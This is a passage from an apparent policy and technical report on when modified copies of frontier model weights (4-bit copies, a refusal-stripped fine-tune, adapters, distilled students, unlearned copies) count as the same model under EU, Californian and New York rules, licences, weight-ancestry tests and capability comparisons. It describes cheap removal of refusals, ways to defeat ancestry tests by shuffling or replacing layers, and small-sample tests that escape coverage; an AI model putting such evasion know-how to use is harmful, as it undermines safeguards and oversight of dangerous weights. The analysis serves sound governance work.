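The legal status of the same weights can also depend on who made them. If the original's developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on further reinforcement learning, it still has the same model, but a licensee that does the same becomes the provider of a modified model. The rule assigns responsibility and doesn't measure how far the two files differ. When a customer fine-tunes through the provider's own service, control over the weights is an important factor in deciding which of them made the change.

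### Where does a distilled student fall?

Derivative D, the 30-billion-parameter student, is the hard case. If its training from random weights counts as a large pre-training run, a new lifecycle begins and D is a new model. But D could also count as a "subsequent development" of the original, since the Commission names distillation among the techniques providers use to develop a model.

Under the annex on counting compute, compute used to train a parent model in distillation need not count towards the student's total, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The Commission therefore allows for students that are the same model as their parent as well as students that are not. The more natural reading is that a student with its own pre-training run is a new model, while a student that starts as a pruned copy of the original continues the original's lifecycle.

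If D is new, it has systemic risk only if it qualifies on its own account, and the counting rules then matter a lot. Say the developer trains D on 2 trillion tokens, all written by the original:

- Training D takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Writing the text takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because the model only has to run forwards. That is 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider must count it, because the text is not public.
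- The 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that trained the original do not count.

The total is about 4.4 × 10^24, less than half of the 10^25 threshold. If the original had written three versions of every passage and the developer had kept the best, the discarded versions would count too. The total would rise to about 1.2 × 10^25, and the Act would presume that D has systemic risk. If the developer had started D from a pruned copy of the original, all of the original's training compute would count, because the total includes the compute used to produce any weights that a model reuses.

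These three versions of D might be equally dangerous and equally attractive to a thief. The first would have no cybersecurity duty under the systemic-risk rules unless the Commission designated it individually. The Commission can do this for a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU's Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following a voluntary code. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out the code's safety and security chapter, which defines "model" in two ways. When a signatory assesses and reduces risk, "model" means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any versions in wide use. Derivative B, the non-refusing variant, is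 therefore part of the model under this definition. When a signatory compares two models, "model" means a single version.

One such comparison allows lighter treatment for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The signatory first needs a safe reference model. This is a model that was already on the market before the Code came out, or one that has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The signatory must know the reference model well, down to details of its architecture, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Another model is then similarly safe, with regard to one particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

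1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the risk to come about than with the reference model.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the model's scores are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard a minor increase that adds no material risk.
3. No known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there is no other reasonable ground to expect an increase.

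The signatory must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped.

The second condition alone would test capability equivalence in only one direction, since a far weaker model also passes. Derivative B fails the third condition because it lacks the original's refusals, even though its scores may equal the original's. Derivative A, the 4-bit copy, probably passes all three. A strict assessor might object that a file a quarter of the size is easier to steal, and the Code lists vulnerability to theft among the sources of risk.

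The developer of a similarly safe model can skip independent outside evaluations, the six-monthly update of the model's risk report, and the publication of a summary. Its security duties don't change, so a developer that shows its 4-bit copy to be similarly safe must guard the file as before.

### The Code's security exemption

Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access, but it does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with publicly downloadable parameters. This is presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free to download.

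Samwald and colleagues list this exemption among the comparisons that concern a single version, so a developer can apply it to each derivative separately. The student D could be exempt while its teacher is heavily guarded, even though the EU's lifecycle rule might treat the two as one model. The set of exempt models also grows whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

The word "inferior" is ambiguous because the Code has no rule for comparing models with mixed strengths. A small student that its developer trained on virology could be worse than a public model at nearly everything else but better at virology. Derivative E, the unlearned copy, has frontier ability in general but scores poorly on biology. If "inferior" means inferior overall, E stays protected and the virology student does not. If it means inferior in each dangerous area, the student is protected, and E may lose protection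 for biology even if a thief could restore the knowledge in a few days. Signatories have to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours protecting both, but a developer who wanted to save money could find support for weaker protection.

Where the commitment does apply, it deals with copies better than most documents do. The Code requires a secure internal register of every device and location where unreleased parameters are stored, along with encryption and alerts when someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device. The register must cover "all copies", so an unregistered 4-bit file on a test server breaches the measure, whatever the developer calls it.

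### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model. For example, a developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

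This clause is meant to stop developers from splitting one training effort into several smaller ones. It also means that a fine-tuned variant keeps its ancestor's compute in its total, so further training cannot take it out of the law's scope. A 4-bit copy should stay in scope too, because rounding the weights does not undo the training behind them. The student D, at 3.6 × 10^23 operations, is far below the threshold, and California has no rule for adding the teacher's compute. The law defines a "model weight" as a parameter in a frontier model, so D's parameters are not model weights under the statute.

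California requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer, and then to do what the framework describes. The law sets no minimum level of security, so it does not require strong protection for derivatives A, B and E. It also largely leaves the developer to decide whether a modified model is still the same model. A "substantially modified version" of a model needs its own transparency report when the developer releases it, and each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

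New York's RAISE Act initially went further. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 also covered models produced by knowledge distillation from a frontier model. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, and the smaller model was covered if its compute cost over $5 million. The student D would have been covered if its compute cost more than that.

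New York's governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the distillation clause, and the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms this. Its definition of a frontier model matches California's almost word for word. A distilled model is covered only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

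Both states also require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If someone copied derivative A in California without causing such harm, the theft might never appear in a state report under that heading. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a signatory reports a serious breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

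California's definitions may change soon. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

### SB 1047 and the withdrawn export rule

Two earlier American texts explicitly addressed derivatives. The first was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to guard against catastrophic misuse before they began training. They would have had to secure the covered model "and all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer", including against attackers as capable as state-backed hackers.

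A covered model derivative was an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, a copy with a limited amount of fine-tuning, or a copy combined with other software. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model. That compute threshold was 30% of the 10^26 operations that defined a covered model, close to the EU's one-third. It was fixed, while the EU's threshold rises with the size of the original model.

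SB 1047 had a strange drafting flaw in that the limited fine-tuning in its third category also had to cost more than $10 million. The licensee's 10 billion tokens of non-refusal training would take about 42,000 chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and would cost well under $1 million. Read literally, the bill would have covered the resulting model neither as a derivative, since the training cost too little, nor as a new covered model, since there was too little training. The legislature can hardly have intended this, because the bill elsewhere treats removing safeguards as one of the modifications developers should worry about. Still, SB 1047 came closer than any law now in force to a direct answer on weight controls. It would clearly have covered the 4-bit copy and left out the student, which is not a copy.

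The second text, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, controlled exports of AI chips and of the secret weights of certain advanced models. A note on weights produced abroad specified that controlled weights include those further trained or modified through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Without such a clause, an exporter could round the weights to 4 bits and send them abroad as a different product. Some foreign recipients could receive weights without a licence, but only if they stored them securely. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025.

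### Export controls and distillation proposals in 2026

According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the department returned to export controls on weights in June 2026. It reportedly told Anthropic in a letter that the company's Mythos and Fable models needed export licences, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards.

Some members of Congress want to act against the copying of outputs. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a bill under which the national standards institute, NIST, would help companies counter foreign campaigns to distil American models. A separate House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to adopt it. The executive branch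 had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

These proposals are aimed at outsiders, not at how a developer stores a student that it made itself.

### Licences that count students as derivatives

The broadest definitions are in licences for models that anyone can download. The OpenRAIL licences ("RAIL" stands for Responsible AI Licence) let people use and alter a model but forbid certain harmful uses. The version written for the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 defines derivatives as modifications of the model, works based on it, and any other model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations or output. This definition expressly includes distillation and training on synthetic data. Google used nearly the same wording in its 2024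 terms for the Gemma models, but clarified that outputs themselves are not derivatives.

Both definitions depend on purpose. A model trained on Gemma's answers is a derivative if its developer was trying to make it perform like Gemma, but not if some of those answers just happened to be in training data collected from the web. Neither definition sets a minimum for compute, size or capability, so a model with a thousandth of its teacher's parameters can qualify.

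Under Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.1, anyone who uses the model's outputs to train another model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the start of its name. This applies whether or not the new model counts as a derivative.

Applied to the five test cases, the definitions diverge most over the adapter and the student:

| Derivative | EU guidelines (made by the provider) | California and New York | SB 1047 (vetoed) | OpenRAIL and Gemma terms |
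|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4-bit copy | Same model | Frontier model | Derivative | Derivative |
| B: non-refusing variant | Same model | Frontier model | Derivative in spirit, but too cheap on a literal reading | Derivative |
| C: adapter alone | Part of the same model's development | Unclear, since it is not a model | Unclear, since it is not a copy | Probably a derivative |
| D: student | Probably a new model | Outside the law | Outside the bill | Derivative |
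| E: unlearned copy | Same model | Frontier model | As for B | Derivative |

### Why can a licence reach further than a security rule?

A licensor's claim on a distilled student model rests mainly on contract. Whoever downloads the teacher model accepts the licence terms, and the parties can define "derivative" almost as they like. Copyright offers weaker support, because a derivative work in copyright law must include some protected expression from the earlier work. Courts have not settled whether weights are protected, the student contains none of the teacher's weights, and American law gives no copyright to text that a machine wrote without human authorship.

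A broad definition also puts little burden on the licensor. Google does not have to find, list or guard every student model trained from Gemma. Whoever makes the student model has to pass on the use restrictions, and the two sides can argue about where the training data came from if a dispute arises years later. A security rule has to work before anything goes wrong, so the holder must know today which files it covers and pay for encryption, access limits and monitoring on each of them. If developers applied the Gemma definition to their weight controls, a tiny model that imitates the original's answers to billing questions would need the same protection as the original. Staff would soon look for ways around such a rule, and the files that matter would be harder to pick out.

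Licences also cover too little. A contract binds only the people who accepted it, so a licence does not bind thieves or, arguably, anyone who trains a student model on answers that a customer has posted online. Nor does it apply to a company's own internal copies, since a developer does not license its model to itself. A 4-bit build on a research server and a variant in a testing lab that does not refuse requests are both derivatives under the broadest licence definition in use, but no licence governs how their owner stores them.

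## Is a copy covered because it shares the original's parameters?

Under the shared-parameter test, a derivative gets the original's protection if its weights descend from the original's. The developer can usually tell whether they do, because the software that quantizes, prunes or fine-tunes a model can log its input and output files. It can also automatically attach the original's security label to the new file.

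The developer can also apply the test before anyone has checked the derivative for dangerous abilities. Suppose an engineer makes derivative A, the 4-bit copy, on a Monday, and the evaluation team can't evaluate it until Friday. A rule based on scores needs a separate provision for the days in between, when a thief could already take the file. Under the shared-parameter test, the copy has the original's protection as soon as it exists, even if it later scores 79 where the original scored 80, or the evaluators fail to bring out everything it can do.

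The word "descend" is ambiguous because it could mean that two files are identical, that their parameter values are close, or that a record shows one was made from the other.

### Identical files

The strictest reading uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Identical files always have the same hash. Changing a single bit gives a file a hash that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A company can therefore search its servers for stray copies of the original by comparing hashes.

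Quantizing a model changes its hash, because it changes nearly every number in the file, as when the weight 0.237 became the whole number 5 in the earlier example. Fine-tuning even a single weight also changes the hash, and so does saving the same numbers in another file format. None of the derivatives A to E would match the original, so a promise limited to matching hashes would cover only exact copies.

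### Close weights

The developer could fix this by allowing some tolerance and covering every model whose weights have a similarity to the original's above some cut-off. One common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers (a vector) and compares the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 when one vector is a scaled-up version of the other and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

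But the same model can be written in many ways. For example, a tiny network might have one input, x, and two hidden units, which compute intermediate values between input and output. One unit computes 2x and the other −x, and each gives zero if its result is negative. The output is 3 times the first unit's value plus 5 times the second's. For x = 4, the units give 8 and 0, so the output is 24.

Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes all four numbers in the list, from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3). The cosine similarity drops to 26/39, or about 0.67, but the network's output stays the same for every x. For x = 4, for example, it is still 5 × 0 + 3 × 8 = 24.

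Large models allow far more of these reorderings. Each feed-forward block of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, which an engineer could arrange in more than 10^53,000 orders without affecting the model's answers. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered one network's units to line up with another's, which let them merge the two.

A developer could search for the best reordering before measuring the distance, but would still have to choose a cut-off, and distance is a poor guide to how much a model's performance has changed. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) added random noise to two small models' embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. With noise at 0.3 times the typical size of the embedding weights, cosine similarity fell to 0.958 in both models. On MMLU,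 a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%, Llama 3.2 3B lost under three points, while Qwen3 0.6B lost more than ten.

More refined measures can also mislead. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared the main directions of two models' weight matrices and scored the directions that had moved most, with 1 meaning no movement. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, an 8-bit copy scored 0.947, a 4-bit copy 0.357, and the official version trained to follow instructions 0.823. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore cover the instruction-trained version but leave out the 4-bit copy, even though the 4-bit copy is meant to behave just like the original.

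### Documented descent

Under the remaining reading, a derivative is covered if the developer's records show that someone made it from the original, whatever its parameter values are now. Reordering, rounding or reformatting the parameters doesn't affect coverage, because the file still came from the original. The EU's lifecycle rule takes this approach for changes that a provider makes to its own model.

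Records also show which model was derived from which. Suppose a developer trains one base model and makes two products from it, a protected frontier model and a weak customer-service model. The weak model is a sibling of the protected one, not a derivative, but their weights will look closely related. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their methods cannot reconstruct such family trees, and the Stanford team behind the tests described next acknowledges the same limitation in its own.

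Records miss any copy that nobody logged. An engineer may copy a file to a test server by hand, or a team may inherit a model from colleagues who have left. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes this as a problem inside large organisations too. When an audit finds a fault in a foundation model, the company has to find every model its teams built on it, and the records may be missing or wrong. When they are, the weights can provide evidence of a model's origin.

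### How do researchers test for shared ancestry?

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the reordering problem into a statistical test. If two models started from separate random weights, there is no reason for unit 1 in one to resemble unit 1 in the other, so shuffling one model's units should make the two models more similar about as often as it makes them less similar. If one model descends from the other, the original order should match much better than any shuffled order.

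The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between the two models' weights.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, and measure again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 99 times.
4. Count how often a shuffled version comes as close as the unshuffled one.

If none does, the p-value is 0.01, so independent models would produce a result this extreme once in a hundred comparisons. The tester therefore sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the threshold. A faster variant pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the pairs are in the same order, and combines the results from all the layers.

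Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture, and identified all 69 related pairs. For the related pairs they report in detail, the faster tests gave p-values below 10^−307, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. When they compared Llama 2 7B with four unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88.

A harder check for false alarms compared two models trained on the same data with the same method, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Across four stages of training and four tests, the 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, roughly what chance would produce, so similar training alone did not make the models look related.

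Shuffling a model's hidden units after fine-tuning can defeat the simple tests, so Zhu and colleagues built a more robust one. In most current models, each feed-forward unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together or the model breaks. The new test matches units between the two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It also separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, but its p-values, unlike those of the simple tests, have no mathematical guarantee. The team used it to work out which layers Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make two smaller models.

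Zhang and Goldstein begin with the embeddings. They compute the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's, then check how close this rotation is to a plain reordering. For embeddings with n numbers per token, the match score c reaches n when the two tables are identical. The p-value is approximately

p ≈ n! · exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! (n factorial, the number of possible orderings) corrects for picking the best one. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, n is 896, so the result is meaningful only if c exceeds about 102.

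In one experiment, the researchers deleted this model's embeddings, switched it to a different tokenizer, and continued training. After 1.6 billion tokens, c was 94.5, below the threshold, so the test found no relationship, although the model had inherited all its other layers. An inspector who examined only the embeddings at that point would have missed a real descendant. After 3.3 billion tokens, c was 179.6 and the test detected the relationship, with p about 10^−4,750.

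Zhang and Goldstein's method made no errors on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such methods. According to *SetPrint* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, LeaFBench has 13 source models and 149 targets, or up to 1,937 pairs. The targets include fine-tuned and quantized variants and, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), merged and distilled ones. Four rival methods had accuracies from 81.2% to 99.6%. They found 37% to 99% of the related pairs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of the unrelated ones. LeaFBench has no pruned models, so Zhang and Goldstein also compared 25 other models with one another, some of them pruned or enlarged, and correctly identified every known relationship.

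Chen and colleagues also used a simpler fingerprint alongside their measure of directions. They computed the overall size of the weights in each layer, then correlated the resulting sequences between models. They tested 57 pairs of public models and a slightly noisy version of each pair. Every pair with a common base model scored at least 0.997, while pairs of different-sized models from the same series scored at most 0.930. The score stayed at 0.999 or higher after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, removal of up to 30% of the weights, merging, and distillation into a student that started from an existing model.

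These are strong results, but some other fingerprints based on weights are more fragile. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that two of them collapsed after aggressive structured pruning. The same two lost similarity on some heavily fine-tuned models in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), and one of them became unstable on one quantized model. A company that relies on such a test should check it against the kinds of derivative that its own staff make. (Tests that see only a model's outputs make more mistakes, with Nikolić and colleagues finding 80–90% of derived models.)

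### Applying the test to the five derivatives

The three readings give different answers for the five test cases:

| Derivative | Identical file | Close weights | Documented descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4-bit copy | No | Depends on the measure | Yes |
| B: non-refusing variant | No | Probably | Yes |
| C: adapter alone | No | Nothing to compare | Unclear |
| D: student | No | No | No |
| E: unlearned copy | No | Probably | Yes |

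Documented descent is the version of the test worth defending because only it covers A, B and E reliably. It gives a full-size copy that has lost its refusals the same protection as the original, with no argument about how to score the copy. It also prevents the developer from storing E, the unlearned copy, less securely just because it does badly on biology questions.

D is not covered, because its weights started out random and it learned only from text. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent of its teacher. If D had started from somebody else's public model, an ancestry test would link it to that model and not to its teacher. Chen and colleagues saw this with a student that DeepSeek had trained from a Qwen model to imitate DeepSeek's R1. The student scored 0.999 against its Qwen base. Whether a student deserves protection for what it learned from outputs is a separate question.

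C is hard to classify because it contains none of the original's weights, yet the developer could not have trained it without them. Outsiders can sometimes detect that a model is running with an adapter. Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) did this for image generators, using only the generated pictures, in *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*. But an adapter file by itself contains little that an ancestry test could match against the original.

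A workable rule, based on the developer's logs, is to count a file of parameters as a descendant if the job that wrote it loaded the original's weights. This rule covers C, because training an adapter means running the original and adjusting the corrections. It still excludes D, whose training job read only saved text. But the boundary is arbitrary, because D would be covered if the developer had trained it with the original running alongside and supplying its probabilities live.

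Counting C as a descendant does not determine how well the developer must guard it. A thief who already has the original could steal C instead of training it, which matters a lot if C removes refusals and hardly at all if C only speeds up text generation. The shared-parameter test cannot distinguish these cases because it does not depend on what a file does.

### What about harmless descendants?

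Because the test doesn't depend on a model's ability, it also covers files that hardly anyone would want to steal. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B is a pruned descendant of Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhang and Goldstein put the probability that the match is a coincidence at 10^−6,918. If a developer pruned its trillion-parameter original down to one billion parameters to complete sentences on phones, the result would be just as clearly a descendant. On a strict reading, the developer would have to keep it on the same locked-down servers as the original and could never put it on a phone.

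In an extreme case from the noise experiment, with noise as large as the embedding weights, Llama 3.2 3B scored 26% on the multiple-choice exam, about the same as guessing. The alignment score was still above 99% of its maximum, so the ruined model was still identifiable as a descendant of the original.

Covering too much, as the broadest licence definitions do, can weaken security as well as waste money. If the strongest controls apply to hundreds of minor builds, many more engineers will need access, and some will keep copies elsewhere for convenience.

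The best reply is to give every descendant the original's protection by default, and let the developer move one to a lower level after showing evidence that a thief would gain little from it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar default for the models the company stored. This default is preferable because a developer that guards a harmless file too heavily can correct the mistake later, but it cannot get back a dangerous file that somebody has stolen.

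The reply requires evidence from hazard evaluations and from attempts to restore lost abilities, and the test was attractive partly because it avoided that work. Still, the developer has to do the work only for files it wants to release, and those files stay protected in the meantime. It could also reduce the work by testing one build and applying the result to others made from the same original by exactly the same recipe.

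### How much retraining ends descent?

If a model counted as a descendant for as long as anyone could detect the relationship, it might never stop being one. Zhu and colleagues still found a clear link between Llama 2 7B and Llemma, a mathematics model with 750 billion tokens of further training, or 37.5% of what Llama 2 was trained on. If another company did that much further training today, it would pass the European Commission's one-third threshold, yet the model's origin would still be unmistakable from its weights.

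Zhang and Goldstein explain why the traces last. Training changes weights in directions that improve the model's predictions. Reordering the units or consistently rotating the whole system of numbers doesn't change the predictions, so training has almost no tendency to do either, and the original arrangement survives. The argument is exact only under idealised conditions, but they report very strong matches even after training on trillions of additional tokens.

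The arrangement comes from the model's random starting weights. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random text to untrained models and found that each already predicted certain next words more often than others, depending on its random seed. In one model with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token from a vocabulary of around 50,000 was the top prediction for about 10% of the inputs. With another seed, a different token was the most common top prediction. These biases persisted through training, and Li and colleagues used them to tell apart models that differed only in their seed.

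A positive ancestry test shows that two models share a starting point, but it is weaker evidence that one contains anything valuable from the other. Zhang and Goldstein count two models as related if they began from the same seed, even if all their training was separate. A thief who took such a sibling would get nothing of value from the frontier model. A model should therefore not count as a descendant just because its ancestry is detectable, since the signal can remain after everything that made the original worth protecting is gone.

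Ending coverage after a fixed amount of retraining is not much better. A cut-off at a third of the original's training compute would exempt a model that had been retrained entirely to improve at cyberattacks, but still cover one that had lost most of its abilities in a few hours of careless pruning. If a developer can already get a descendant exempted by showing evidence, an expiry rule is unnecessary, because a model that has lost what it inherited and gained nothing equally dangerous should be able to qualify.

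Replacing layers makes a model's descent harder to trace in the records. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, discarded one of its 32 feed-forward blocks, and trained a new block from random weights to reproduce the old one's outputs. They repeated this for each block in turn. The sturdier test detected the link to Llama 2 every time, even when they applied it to the new block alone. They never replaced all the blocks in one model, but a developer could keep replacing parts until none of the original's weights remained. The resulting model could do nearly everything the original does, yet its descent would appear only in a log of which jobs had accessed the original's weights, not in one that tracks only copied weights.

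## Is a copy covered because it scores the same on hazard evaluations?

The capability-equivalence test covers a derivative if it does about as well as the original on hazard evaluations. If somebody replaces the original's layers one by one until none of its weights remain, the test still covers the rebuilt model as long as it can do what the original does, whatever the logs contain.

The case for the test is that developers guard weights because a thief could use them to cause harm. If two files would give a thief the same help with a pathogen, it makes little sense to secure one and leave the other on a shared server, however each was made. A test based on ability treats the two files alike and leaves out harmless descendants such as the pruned phone model. It also fits the safety frameworks, which attach duties to what a model can do, and it works on files that nobody logged. Even the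 shared-parameter test relies on hazard evaluations when a developer wants to exempt a harmless descendant.

### Equal to the original, or above a threshold?

Being as capable as the original is different from being dangerous enough to protect. Suppose again that the developer promised stronger safeguards for models scoring above 60, and the original scores 80. A rule that covers only copies as capable as the original would exclude a student model that scores 65, even though the student is above the threshold. If the original had scored 50, a 4-bit copy scoring 49 would count as equally capable, but neither would need special protection.

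Under an equality rule, a copy's coverage can also change even though the file hasn't. If "the original" means the current flagship, last year's copy, which scores 80, loses coverage when the developer launches a new flagship that scores 95. The developer also has to compare every derivative in a series with the first, because a series might score 80, 77, 74 and 71, where each is within 5 points of the one before but the last is 9 points below the first.

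If protection should depend on how dangerous a model is, the threshold is the better rule. Checking for equal scores is still a useful shortcut. OpenAI separates automated tests from "deep dives", which include laboratory studies and long sessions with outside experts. No developer can repeat a laboratory study for every 4-bit build, but if the automated tests show that a build matches the original, the developer can reuse the original's deep-dive results.

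### How far apart are two models?

Pacchiardi and colleagues give formulas for comparing models by general abilities and by individual answers. Any equality rule needs a measure like theirs, though they did not write about theft.

Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, which is a list of ability levels in four broad cognitive domains. The level in each domain depends on how difficult the questions can get before the model starts failing. If O is the original's profile and C the copy's, there are two natural distances:

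d₁ = Σ |Oᵢ − Cᵢ|

d∞ = max |Oᵢ − Cᵢ|

The L1 distance between two models' hazard profiles is the sum of the differences across all domains, and the L∞ distance is the largest single difference. If the original's profile is (4, 5, 3, 4) and the copy's is (4, 4, 3, 3), the differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the L1 distance is 2 and the L∞ distance is 1. A cut-off of 1.5 would make the copy a different model under L1 and the same model under L∞.

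Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it counts every change and because successive changes add up. If quantizing a model moves it by 2 and pruning the result moves it by another 3 in the same direction, the final model is 5 away from the original. L∞ does not have this property.

For weight controls, neither distance is quite right, even if the four numbers are scores in hazard areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Both ignore whether a derivative scores higher or lower than the original, so under L1 a derivative at (4, 5, 3, 6), which is more dangerous than the original, is as far away as the weaker copy. Both also place specialised models too far from the original. A small model at (1, 5, 1, 1) is 8 away in total and 3 at most, yet it matches the original in the second area and would be just as useful to a thief interested in that area. A security rule should therefore check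 whether the derivative comes close to the original, or passes the threshold, in any single area.

The other method compares the two models' answers question by question. CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement) measures how often two models agree, including on the same wrong answer, and corrects for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

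The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, but a simpler version needs only the chosen answers. If two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, by chance they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. κ is then 0.86 if they agree on 95% of the questions, and 0.13 if they agree on 70%.

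A 4-bit copy and its original would probably make many of the same mistakes, while two unrelated models of equal skill would probably share fewer. CAPA measures this overlap after adjusting for accuracy. It is therefore better evidence of whether two models are related than of how dangerous they are, because the models in both pairs are equally knowledgeable.

Either method requires someone to choose a cut-off, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call "mostly a policy choice". More data would show how many altered models fall on each side of a given cut-off, but not where to set it.

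### When does a test show that two scores are equal?

Even with an agreed cut-off, a developer sees only scores on a limited number of questions. Say the original gets 72% on a 400-question hazard evaluation and the derivative gets 68%. If the two sets of answers are independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.72 × 0.28/400 + 0.68 × 0.32/400) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +10 points. Zero is inside the interval, so the test has not shown that the derivative is weaker. Ten is inside it too, so the test hasn't shown that the models are within 5 points of each other either.

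People often read "no significant difference" as "the same". To show equality, the tester has to fix a margin beforehand and then check that the whole interval for the difference fits inside it. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, uses a slightly narrower 90% interval, here about −1 to +9, which doesn't fit within 5 points of zero either. Even if both models scored exactly 70%, two independent samples would need about 650 questions each before the 95% interval fit within 5 points of zero.

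Pairing the two models' results question by question reduces the uncertainty a lot. Both models normally answer the same 400 questions, and most questions are easy for both or hard for both. Suppose both models get the same 264 right and the same 104 wrong, the original alone gets 24 right, and the derivative alone gets 8. The scores are still 72% and 68%, but only the 32 questions on which the models differ contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error falls to 1.4 points, and the interval for the difference narrows to between 1.3 and 6.7 points. The derivative is now clearly weaker, but the gap could still be more than 5 points.

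In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test on AI agents that handle customer requests with software tools. They compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions in ten combinations of model and subject, with 114 tasks and four attempts at each. They paired the results by task and allowed a margin of 7.5 points. The two versions were equal within that margin in seven combinations, and the intervals were too wide to tell in the other three. With the same margin, the two models in the paired example would count as equal even though one is demonstrably worse.

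Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters as much as the arithmetic. If a derivative is covered only once someone has shown it to be equal, a developer can escape the rule by running a small test. With independent samples of 100 questions, the interval extends about 13 points on each side, so even an exact copy could not be shown to be equal and would not be covered. The safer rule requires proof for an exemption. The derivative stays covered until the whole interval lies beyond the margin or, under a threshold rule, until the plausible range of its own score is below the threshold. The 68% derivative would stay covered under a 5-point margin.

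### What does quantization do to a model's scores?

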